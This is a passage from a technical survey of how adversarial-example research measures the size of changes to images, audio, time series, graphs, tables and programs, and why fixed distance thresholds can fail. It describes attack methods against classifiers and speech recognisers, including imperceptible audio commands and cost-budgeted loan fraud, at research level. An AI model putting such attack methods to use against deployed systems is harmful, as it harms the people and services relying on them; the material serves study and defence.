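| moves five pixels | 1.41 | −0.14 | 5 |
| becomes half as bright | 0.5 | 0.64 | undefined |
| disappears | 1 | 0 | undefined |

SSIM handles the dimmed line well but does no better than L2 on the shifts. It can also fail on real images. One of the shifted and rotated pictures in Sharif and colleagues' paper scores only 0.36. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph. The result scored 0.95 against the original, while a copy of the original with faint noise scored 0.87, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the face swap and reject the noisy copy.

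Wasserstein distance is the only one of the three that separates the short shift from the long one. It requires both images to have the same total brightness, which is why two entries are undefined. It adds up movements regardless of how they affect what the image shows. Moving a tenth of the ink in a handwritten digit by ten pixels gives the same distance as shifting the whole digit by one, but only the first could turn it into another digit. Sen and colleagues found that earth mover's distance fits human judgement poorly, but they computed it on histograms of pixel values, which ignore position, so their result does not establish how well the version described here fits.

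An attack limited by Wasserstein distance must repeatedly bring its candidate back inside the permitted set, which is slow to do exactly. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) introduced a faster approximation. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that this approximation left the attack well short of the distance limit, so a classifier tested with it would have looked more robust than it was.

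A more direct way to allow shifts is to limit the movement itself, for instance to a few degrees of rotation and a few pixels of translation. The right limit depends on the task, since a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Warping attacks give each pixel p its own displacement (u, v) and add up how much neighbouring pixels p and q disagree:

cost = Σ √((u_p − u_q)² + (v_p − v_q)²).

This penalty keeps the warp smooth. But if every pixel moves by the same amount, all the differences are 0, so the penalty is 0 whether the picture shifts by one pixel or fifty. The penalty therefore has to be combined with a limit on how far pixels may move.

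### Comparing a network's activations

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, measures distance inside a neural network trained to recognise images. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the image. The program scales each list to length 1, subtracts the lists for the two images, and squares the length of the difference. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula as

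LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (w_l / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x′)‖²,

where φ_l(x) is the scaled list at row h and column w of layer l, H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and w_l is a weight fitted to human judgements. If the activations at one position are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08.

This version can violate the triangle inequality because it uses squares. Two steps of length 1 in the same direction score 1 each, but together they score 4. Some researchers leave out the squaring and the fitted weights, which restores the inequality but puts the scores on a different scale.

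LPIPS is less sensitive to shifts than SSIM, though shifts still affect it. Ghildyal and Liu used each measure to judge which of two distorted images was closer to a reference, then shifted both distorted images by one pixel. On images 64 pixels high, the shift reversed the result in 12.3 per cent of cases for L2, 13.1 per cent for SSIM and 6.8 per cent for LPIPS. Blurring the signal inside the LPIPS network, along with other changes to its design, reduced its rate to 3.5 per cent.

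### Training against a perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS, without the squaring, to limit the size of changes in both an attack and a defence. The attack raises the classifier's error as far as it can, with a penalty once the distance exceeds the limit. The defence, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), runs a quick version of this attack on each training image and trains the classifier to label the result correctly. The distance can be computed with a separate network or with the classifier itself. If the classifier is used, the measure changes as the classifier learns.

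They first checked LPIPS against human judgments. Participants saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each and said whether the two were the same, giving about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This is a strong result, but it concerns averages for whole attacks, so it does not establish that LPIPS ranks individual images equally well.

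The table gives the accuracy of classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. "All five" is the share of images a classifier got right under every one of five attacks: L∞, L2, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. The last column gives accuracy under the attack limited by LPIPS.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | Warping | All five | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
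| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against warping | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT did much better than the others against all five attacks together, although it had not trained against any of them. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16.5 points and failed almost completely against the full-strength LPIPS attack. This classifier had supplied its own distances during training, while the test used distances from a separate network. But a version that used a separate network for both still had only 1.6 per cent accuracy against the attack. PAT therefore helped against several simpler attacks but did not make the classifier reliable within the LPIPS limit.

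Several studies from 2026 still use a norm to limit the change, and use LPIPS to measure how visible the result is. Changes within the same norm limit can have very different LPIPS distances. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two methods with the same L∞ limit of 8/255. One had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other because it altered 99.3 per cent of the pixels instead of 61.3 per cent. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) took an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes and added a limit of 4/255 on each change. The median LPIPS distance fell by 68 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 89.4 to 85.5 per cent.

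A low LPIPS distance can also be hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack within 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067. Saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. An LPIPS threshold that excluded the attack would also exclude the crop.

### Attacks on the measure itself

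LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small changes can mislead that network too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 comparisons in which all the human judges had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. They altered the closer image by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels to make the measure rate the other one as closer. In a separate attack, they changed a single pixel.

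| Measure | Agreed with people before attack | Of those, reversed by slight changes | Of those, reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often before the attack, but after the attack's slight changes it still gave the right answer in only about 20 per cent of all comparisons, compared with about 61 per cent for L2. DISTS, another network-based measure, was much more robust to slight changes, so learned measures differ in how vulnerable they are.

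Sen and colleagues had seen a related effect when they measured distance in the last hidden layer of a recognition network. For a picture of a macaw, changes that people could only just notice had a median distance of 1.8 when they were scattered red dots and 13.6 when they came from an adversarial attack. The adversarial changes produced larger distances because they are designed to disturb networks. This may help explain why Sen and colleagues got much worse results for network distances than Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared adversarial changes only with each other and used several layers.

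These experiments all make a harmless change look large. An attacker who has to stay within a threshold instead needs a change that matters but has a small measured distance. High reversal rates show that a measure is unstable, but not how often a change that alters the true label would fall within the threshold.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, offer a guarantee against such instability. They start from DreamSim, which scores two images by one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and train a new network f to imitate it. The new network is 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing an image by some L2 distance never moves its embedding further than that distance. Every embedding has length 1, so adding a change δ to one image satisfies

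|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

For a choice between two images a and b, the guarantee gives a radius within which no change to the reference image can reverse the choice. The radius is the difference between the two images' scores divided by the distance between their embeddings. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.5 and the embeddings are 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

The radius is itself an L2 distance, so the guarantee for the perceptual measure relies on the norm that the measure was meant to replace. Many one-pixel shifts will fall outside this radius. The guarantee prevents a tiny pixel change from producing a large score, but a large and important change may still produce a small one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) instead builds its measures on versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks, which improves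 robustness in tests but does not give the same kind of proof.

### Rankings without a metric

People find it easier to say which of several pictures is closest to an original than to quantify the difference. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that uses only such choices. A program generates a batch of altered images and hides any that the classifier still labels as before. A person picks the few that look most like the original. The program then generates a new batch resembling those picks, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to define a distance, because the search method uses only the choice of best candidates.

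The method works only if different people make similar choices. Twenty volunteers each picked the five closest images from sets of up to 20. On average, a volunteer's picks differed from the group average by 0.73 of an image, compared with 1.18 for the images selected using the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute pixel changes). The volunteers agreed well with each other, but the L1 norm matched their choices nearly as well.

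Salamati and colleagues also attacked networks trained to resist L∞ changes. At the smallest training limit, 0.02, a standard attack within that limit never succeeded, while theirs succeeded on 46.7 per cent of digits. The comparison favours their method, which had no limit on distance and counted as a success any misclassified digit that people could still read. But it shows that the networks were far from robust to changes that preserve the true label.

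Asking people is slow. Some of the searches took 180 rounds for one image, though others took three rounds with larger batches. Rankings also provide no threshold, since the closest image in a batch may still be a bad likeness, and they can't be turned into a radius within which a classifier is safe.

### Sound

Studies of attacks on speech recognition often give the size of a change in decibels relative to the original recording:

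20 log₁₀ (max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|).

The size of a change to a recording can be measured in decibels by dividing the L∞ norm of the change, which is its loudest point, by that of the recording and putting the ratio on a logarithmic scale. If the loudest point of the recording is 0.5 and that of the change is 0.005, the result is −40 decibels. This measure has the same weakness as a norm on images. A hiss at −40 decibels gets the same score under loud music, where it may be inaudible, as in a pause, where it may be obvious.

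Measures based on psychoacoustic masking account for the way a loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, both while it plays and for a moment after it stops. A program cuts the recording into short frames, measures the strength of each frequency, and calculates how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before a listener would hear it. The attack then keeps its change below these thresholds. Adding up the amounts by which the change exceeds the thresholds gives a single number, which is 0 for a fully masked change. The measure is not symmetric, because an orchestra can mask a faint hiss but not the reverse.

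*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) calculates the thresholds in the same way as MP3 compression, which uses them to discard sounds people cannot hear. Listeners transcribed the altered recordings and rated their quality, which masking greatly improved. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that its masked attack made the system output a chosen full sentence every time, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were imperceptible. The recogniser received this audio directly as a file. A more robust version survived simulated room echoes but did not fully work when played aloud. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) applies masking and room echoes from the start of the search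 instead of adjusting a finished attack.

Masking justifies the assumption that the true label stays the same better than most measures do, because a change that nobody can hear can't alter what people think was said. But it also excludes many harmless changes, such as an audible cough between two words.

### Time series

Two heartbeats of the same shape can be far apart in Euclidean distance if one comes slightly later. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, therefore measure changes by dynamic time warping, which may stretch parts of either signal to line them up. The calculation resembles the table for Levenshtein distance:

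D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min { D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }.

Dynamic time warping matches each reading to one or more consecutive readings in the other signal. Matching a reading several times adds no penalty beyond the differences between the matched readings. The signals (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) are 1.41 apart in the L2 norm and 0 apart after warping.

This freedom breaks the triangle inequality. Let x = (0, 1, 1, 1), y = (0, 0, 0, 1) and z = (0, 0, 0, 0). Stretching makes x and y identical, so the distance between them is 0. The single 1 in y has to match a 0 in z, so the distance between y and z is 1. But each of the three 1s in x has to match a 0 in z, so the distance between x and z is 3, more than the other two distances combined.

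With 100 readings instead of four, the gap becomes much larger. An attacker can raise the last reading of a flat signal from 0 to 1, a change of size 1, then stretch that reading over 99 places, a change of size 0. The result is at distance 99 from the original signal. If the readings come from a breathing monitor and 1 means that the patient has stopped breathing, the second step lengthens a pause from one reading to 99, even though its measured size is 0. A limit on how far the alignment may stretch would prevent this particular case, but someone who knows what the signal means has to set it.

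## Distances for graphs, tables and programs

Unlike with a photograph or a review, people can't look at a network with thousands of links, a row of bank data or a compiled program and judge whether a change to it matters. Researchers who study attacks on such inputs therefore measure how much of the structure has changed, how much money or effort the attacker needs to make the change, or whether the input still does the same thing.

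### Counting edges in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations, and a typical task is to predict each paper's subject. A graph neural network does this by combining a node's own features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a paper by altering its edges, without changing its features.

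The usual distance between two graphs is the number of edges that only one of them contains, which is a metric. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this distance, so inserting or deleting an edge has size 1 and redirecting an edge has size 2. Some attacks add new nodes, such as fake accounts, so a budget for them has to cover both the nodes and their edges.

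A budget can apply to the whole graph or to each node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines a global limit with a local one for each node, and adds a list of the edges the attacker can change. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out why the list matters: many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite edges that a real attacker may not have.

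Global budgets are often a small percentage of all edges, but this can still be a lot for a single node. The citation network Cora has 5,278 edges, so a budget of 5 per cent allows 263 changes anywhere in the graph. Replacing both neighbours of a paper with two edges takes only four changes (two deletions and two additions), so the budget is enough to completely rewire about 65 such papers. A local limit of four changes per node would still allow a paper with two edges to be completely rewired, but four changes would hardly affect a paper with 100 edges.

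### How often a budget changes the label

Nobody can say at what point edge changes in a real graph alter the right answer, so *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes generated from known probabilities. Each node has an equal chance of belonging to either of two classes. Its 21 features are random numbers centred on an average that depends on its class. Each pair of nodes has a 0.63 per cent chance of sharing an edge if their classes match and a 0.15 per cent chance if they don't. On average, a node has about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, as in Cora.

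Gosch and colleagues use the recipe to calculate a node's most likely class from its features and edges, and treat this class as the true label. A node in class A is 4.2 times (0.63/0.15) as likely as a node in class B to have an edge to a given node in class A. If we ignore its features, a node with three neighbours in A and one in B has odds of about 18 to 1 (4.2²) of being in A. Two new edges to nodes in B make the odds even, and a third makes them about 4 to 1 in favour of B.

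Informative features make the label harder to change. Gosch and colleagues varied the distance K between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations. For each K, they generated ten graphs and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. Each time, they linked the new node to nodes of the other class until the budget ran out, and checked whether its most likely class had changed. The table gives the share of new nodes whose most likely class changed. A node's degree is its number of edges.

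| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy with edges | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes | Changes = degree | Changes = degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
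| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, adding a single edge changes the label of one node in eleven, and a budget of the degree plus two can change the labels of nearly all nodes. The budgets are fairly safe only in the bottom row, where the features almost determine the class, so a classifier hardly needs the graph.

A model may keep its answer after the true label has changed, which makes the altered graph an invariance adversarial example. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness and calculate what share of a model's measured robustness it accounts for. If a model keeps its answer through ten changes but the true label switches after seven, the share is 30 per cent. They found a share of 30.3 per cent under a deliberately weak attack on a standard graph neural network at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to each node's degree. Under a strong attack, the share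 was still 11.4 per cent.

A model that ignores edges withstands every change to them, so it would rank first by ordinary robustness. At K = 0.1, 43 per cent of its robustness against the weak attack was over-robustness. Models improved when they also used the known labels of other nodes, spread along the edges. This reduced the standard network's share of over-robustness from 30.3 to 20.9 per cent without making it less accurate. Ordinary robustness scores are still somewhat useful for comparing models, since under strong attacks they ranked the models in the same order as scores that took the true label into account.

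Real graphs may have the same problem. In a version of Cora, the median prediction for papers with a single edge withstood more than ten edge changes. The true labels after such changes are unknown, but in the artificial graphs with K up to 3, the average number of edge changes needed to change a node's true label was no more than the node's degree.

Some attacks must also preserve a statistic of the whole graph, such as how many nodes have each degree, but this doesn't ensure that the labels stay correct. Suppose one edge links nodes i and j in class A, and another links u and v in class B. Replacing them with edges from i to v and from u to j keeps every node's degree the same, but both new edges link nodes in different classes. An attacker can repeat this exchange until most edges in the graph link different classes.

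These results depend on what "true label" means. If a vandal adds false citations to a physics paper, the paper is still about physics, even if it looks like a chemistry paper in the altered graph. Likewise, the nodes in the experiment keep the class they were assigned by coin toss. Gosch and colleagues measure what an ideal judge would conclude from the altered graph, which fits the definition of a labelling oracle. But a defender who expects false links may prefer a model that keeps its original answer.

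### Mixed columns in a table

A table of loan applicants or payments may have columns in different units. Suppose one applicant's income rises from $40,000 to $41,000 and another's age changes from 35 to 45. With age in years, the income change is larger if the table records income in dollars (1,000 against 10) but smaller if it records income in thousands of dollars (1 against 10). Researchers often rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, but then the size of a change depends on the column's most extreme values. If the lowest income is zero, the $1,000 rise has size 0.01 when the highest income is $100,000 and 0.001 when it is $1 million.

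Categories have no natural distances between them either. The usual encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest. Every change of category then has an L2 size of √2, whether an applicant goes from married to separated or from employed to retired.

Columns also depend on each other. According to *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), attacks limited by a norm often break these relationships and produce rows unlike any in the data. The Mahalanobis distance takes the relationships into account. It measures how unusual a row x is by

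√((x − μ) V⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ),

where μ is the list of column averages and V is the matrix of covariances between columns. Take an average applicant, and suppose that income and credit limit each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 puts the applicant at a distance of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. The L2 size is 1.41 in both cases. For two columns, a common cut-off for outliers is 2.45, which only the second change exceeds.

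*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) includes this distance in a benchmark of five attacks on four models and eleven data sets. It also scores each attack by the norm of its changes, the number of columns it alters, and the total change after dividing each column by its standard deviation. On the Electricity data set, even the Carlini and Wagner attack, which did poorly on other tables, fooled three of the four models nearly every time.

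The benchmark scales numerical columns to the range 0 to 1 and tests limits of up to 1. An L∞ limit of 1 lets the attacker replace any number with any other in the column's range. The four scores also don't measure whether the true label stays the same.

### A budget in money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring a change by what it costs the attacker. Each column i has a price cᵢ for changing its value from xᵢ to xᵢ′, and the size of the whole change is the sum

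c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′).

Pricing the changes in each column gives all columns the same unit, usually dollars. A change and its reverse can have different prices, so the sum of the prices is a dissimilarity measure but not always a metric.

One of their data sets contains about 300,000 applications for home loans. They made rough estimates of what it would cost an applicant to change each column. At those prices, an applicant might make these changes:

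| Change to the application | Price |
|---|---|
| Apply on a different weekday | $0.10 |
| Add a work phone number | $10 |
| Own a car at the time of applying | $100 |
| Raise income by $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Raise an outside credit score from 0.5 to 0.75 | $10,000 |
| Total | $12,110.10 |

A $10,000 budget rules out making every change but allows all except the better credit score. An L0 limit would count changing the weekday and improving the credit score as equally large.

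The price for the credit score comes from a simple model. An applicant pays $10,000 to share the credit of someone with a perfect score of 1, which moves the applicant's own score halfway to 1. Going from score s to score s′ therefore costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)).

Moving from 0.9 to 0.95 counts as the same distance as moving from 0.5 to 0.75, although the second change is five times as large under a norm.

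How much an attacker is willing to spend depends on what there is to gain. Kireev and colleagues subtract the cost from the gain g(x), here the amount of the loan, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ. The condition g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ is the same as

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ,

so each application has its own threshold. An attacker who wants a profit of at least $10,000 will spend up to $10,000 on a $20,000 loan and up to $190,000 on a $200,000 loan. The changes in the table are too expensive for the first loan but worthwhile for the second. Counting the whole loan as gain fits an applicant who never intends to repay it.

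Training a model to resist attacks within one fixed budget did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and in one case it increased their profits. Training with a separate threshold for each application worked better. Even when the assumed attackers wanted a profit of at least $1 million, it lowered the attack success rate by 40 per cent without reducing accuracy. But these defences require the defender to estimate the attacker's gains and costs. A lower bound on the costs is enough, because a model that resists an attack at one cost also resists it at a higher cost. If the bound is too high, the model will be less secure than it seems.

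Kireev and colleagues chose not to require that a change preserve the true label. A fraudulent application that wins approval does harm whatever label an ideal judge would give the altered row. Their choice is reasonable when a budget describes an attacker, but it means a defender can't copy the old label to every row within the budget. An applicant who really earns more is a better risk, and a model is right to take this into account.

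Ignoring everything an attacker could change can make a model much less accurate. Kireev and colleagues also tested models with all the changeable columns blanked out, which no attack of the assumed kind can fool. On the loan data, accuracy fell from 68.0 to 55.6 per cent, not far above the 50.1 per cent for guessing. On a data set for detecting automated Twitter accounts, it fell only from 77.5 to 77.3 per cent.

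### Programs that still do the same thing

The size of a change to a program has little to do with its effect. Adding a thousand lines that never run doesn't change the program's behaviour, but replacing "<" with "<=" can create a security flaw. The review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) found that most studies of models that read code therefore require the altered program to behave like the original.

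Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why limits on feature vectors fit programs badly. A malware detector first turns a program into a list of numbers x, for example with a 1 for each permission the program requests and a 0 for each it doesn't. An attack in feature space changes x to x + δ, but there may be no working program with the new list. An attack in problem space changes the program itself. Any addition may need supporting code, whose own features add side effects η, so the detector receives x + δ + η. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance.

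Pierazzi and colleagues consider a maximum feature change less relevant in problem space. Instead, they define an attack by these constraints:

- available transformations: the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as additions only;
- preserved semantics: what the program must still do;
- plausibility: the result must look genuine to a person who inspects it;
- robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

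They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, provided the feature-space attacker may make every change that real programs can produce. A proof that no such feature change fools the detector would therefore cover real programs too. A feature-space attack does not always imply a problem-space attack, because some feature changes correspond to no program. It does if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change, as with the pixels of an image.

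Requiring a changed program to behave like the original keeps its true label fixed without any threshold. Malware, for example, remains malware if it still does the same damage. This works only for labels that depend on behaviour. Renaming every variable to a random letter leaves a program's behaviour intact but should lower its score for readability. Also, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as equivalent if they pass the same set of tests.

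Such small changes can still mislead current AI agents. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find known flaws in software and demonstrate them with an input that crashes the program. They collected 21 kinds of routine edit, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, from real software projects and had a language model apply them. To check that behaviour stayed the same, they ran each project's tests and replayed further inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing. They also confirmed that the flaw was still there. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the edited code is equivalent to the original.

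Across nine combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8 per cent on the original code to 19.1 per cent on the edited code. Six artificial edits from earlier studies, such as removing comments and renaming variables, lowered it only to 26.9 per cent. In one real project, an agent found a flaw in one version but missed it in the next, where the only difference was that two function calls were now in separate files. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the location of an edit matters more than its size.

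Part of the fall may come from the choice of tasks. They included only flaws that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already found in the original code, so almost any rewrite could make the task harder for that model on average. In line with this, four of the edits also lowered its success rate when applied in reverse. But the choice of tasks can't easily explain why routine edits lowered success more than artificial ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol could rewrite the code first and knew which edit it faced, it regained 25.9 percentage points on artificial edits and only 3.5 on routine ones.

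### Structure, cost and function compared

The three approaches differ in what they measure, who bears the cost of a change, and whether they keep the true label fixed.

| | Graphs | Tables | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | number of edges or nodes changed | total price of the changes | whether behaviour stays the same |
| Who pays | nobody in particular; every edge counts as one unit | the attacker, at a different price for each column | the attacker, in engineering and computing time |
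| Is the true label fixed? | no | no, and Kireev and colleagues don't require it | yes, if it depends only on behaviour and the tests miss nothing |

Weighting each change by how hard it is for an attacker to make would make sense for graphs too. A fraudster can easily link two fake accounts, but linking a fake account to a well-known person may require that person's consent. A distance that only counts changed edges treats both links as equal.

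Realistic attacks are slow to compute, so defenders would benefit from being able to train on faster, unrealistic ones instead. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this for text, malware and the network traffic of botnets (groups of hijacked computers) in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For malware, a standard norm-based attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered real files took 45.3 seconds. Training on examples from the fast attacks protected the botnet detector effectively, but it helped the text classifier only a little and the malware detector hardly at all, even when more examples were used.

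To compare the sizes of changes across these fields, Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance an attack moved an input by the distance to the nearest correctly classified input of the target class. By this measure, malware attacks that need little computation made much smaller changes than the realistic ones, and they changed the features in different directions. Training a detector to resist small feature changes therefore did little to prepare it for the large ones that leave malware working.

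## Why a fixed threshold can fail

Some changes that alter the true label are no larger than some harmless ones, whether size is measured by edit counts, embeddings, norms or counts of changed edges. To avoid this problem, a threshold would have to stop just short of the nearest change that alters the label. The right value differs from one input to the next, and for some inputs it is zero.

### The distance to a different label

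The label-changing distance ε*(x) is the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different true label. For a norm, Tramèr and colleagues write it as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor "garbage" }.

For texts and other inputs that can't be added, d(x, x') replaces ‖Δ‖. The formula excludes garbage, so an edit that turns a sentence into nonsense does not count as changing its label. The distance depends on the measure and the oracle but not on any classifier.

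Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with the oracle if every input with the same true label as x is closer to x than any input with a different one:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

With an aligned measure, the rule d(x, x') < ε*(x) would include every input that shares x's label and none from another class. A single exception makes the measure misaligned, and exceptions are easy to find for norms on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They expect similar exceptions in any collection of pictures with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

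*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation, each with an L∞ size of 240/255, left the fruit recognisable. A fourth change of the same size turned the picture into one of a different class. A threshold loose enough to allow the blur would let an attacker move each pixel across nearly its whole range, and so would admit almost any picture.

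### What goes wrong on each side

Suppose the measure is misaligned at x. Then some input x₂ with a different label lies at distance ε*(x) from x, and some input x₁ with the same label as x lies at least as far away. Consider a classifier that labels x correctly and gives the same label to every input within the threshold distance ε of x.

If ε is less than ε*(x), no input within the threshold belongs to another class, so a defender wants the classifier to give the same answer for all of them. But x₁ lies outside the threshold, so the classifier may get it wrong and still have a perfect robustness score. An attacker who can turn x into x₁ can exploit that error.

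If ε is at least ε*(x), then x₂ lies within the threshold. The classifier gives x₂ the same label as x, which is wrong, so x₂ is an invariance adversarial example. (Tramèr and colleagues count a threshold of exactly ε*(x) as too small rather than too large. This hardly matters for pixel values, but it does for edits, which come in whole numbers.)

A threshold that is too large is worse than one that is too small, because any classifier that meets the criterion at x must then make an error. A threshold that is too small leaves the classifier untested on some inputs, but it may still be right about them. Muthukumar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and correctness. Robust accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer stays the same, but a constant answer is correct only where the true label is also constant.

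### Is the firm hiring?

Suppose a program reads notices from firms and determines whether each firm is hiring. The table compares three changes to the notice "We are now hiring".

| Changed notice | Character edits | Is the firm hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| We are noow hiring | 1 | yes |
| We are not hiring | 1 | no |
| We are recruiting | 6 | yes |

Any different text is at least one edit away, and one edit can reverse the answer, so ε*(x) is 1. A threshold of 1 includes the typing error, but it also includes "We are not hiring", so a robust program would have to keep answering "yes" to that notice. Including "We are recruiting" requires a threshold of 6, which also includes many more denials. No threshold includes the first notice in the table and excludes the second. Edit distance takes only whole numbers, so a threshold below 1 includes only the unchanged notice and gives no protection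 against changes.

Counting words doesn't help, because "noow" and "not" each replace one word. Dividing the character edits by the length of the longer text does separate them, but only because the extra letter in "noow" makes that notice 18 characters long. Its distance is 1/18, while the distance for "not" is 1/17. A typing error that replaces a letter, as in "We are niw hiring", also has a distance of 1/17.

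Some of the attacks and defences described earlier forbid character edits that produce another word. This rule would allow "noow" and exclude "not" and "We are now firing", which is also one edit away. It works because it adds some knowledge of English to the edit count. But it also excludes "recruiting", so the program would not be tested on rewordings.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) describes the same conflict for word replacements. In one example, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and one of the questions asks about the difference between analog and digital systems. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" should not change the model's answer, but replacing "difference" with "sameness" should, even though each edit changes only one word.

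### A perfect measure would solve the task

Avoiding these failures with a better measure is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, by showing how to turn each into the other.

An aligned measure for handwritten digits would give a perfect classifier from ten labelled examples and no training. The examples are one image of each digit from 0 to 9, and the classifier gives a new image x the label of the nearest example. If x is a 7, only the example 7 has the same true label as x. Alignment means that this example is closer to x than the other nine are, so the classifier answers correctly. The same argument works for every digit and for any choice of the ten images, however untidy.

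For the other direction, start with a classifier f that always agrees with the oracle and define

d(x, x') = 0 if f(x) = f(x'), and 1 otherwise.

A measure that puts inputs with the same label at distance 0 and all others at distance 1 is aligned, but it is not a metric because different inputs can be at distance 0. It becomes a metric if the distance is 0 for identical inputs, 1 for different inputs with the same label, and 2 for inputs with different labels. The triangle inequality then holds because any two steps between different inputs add up to at least 2, the largest possible distance. A threshold of 1 on this metric is ideal for every input, but computing the metric requires already having the perfect classifier.

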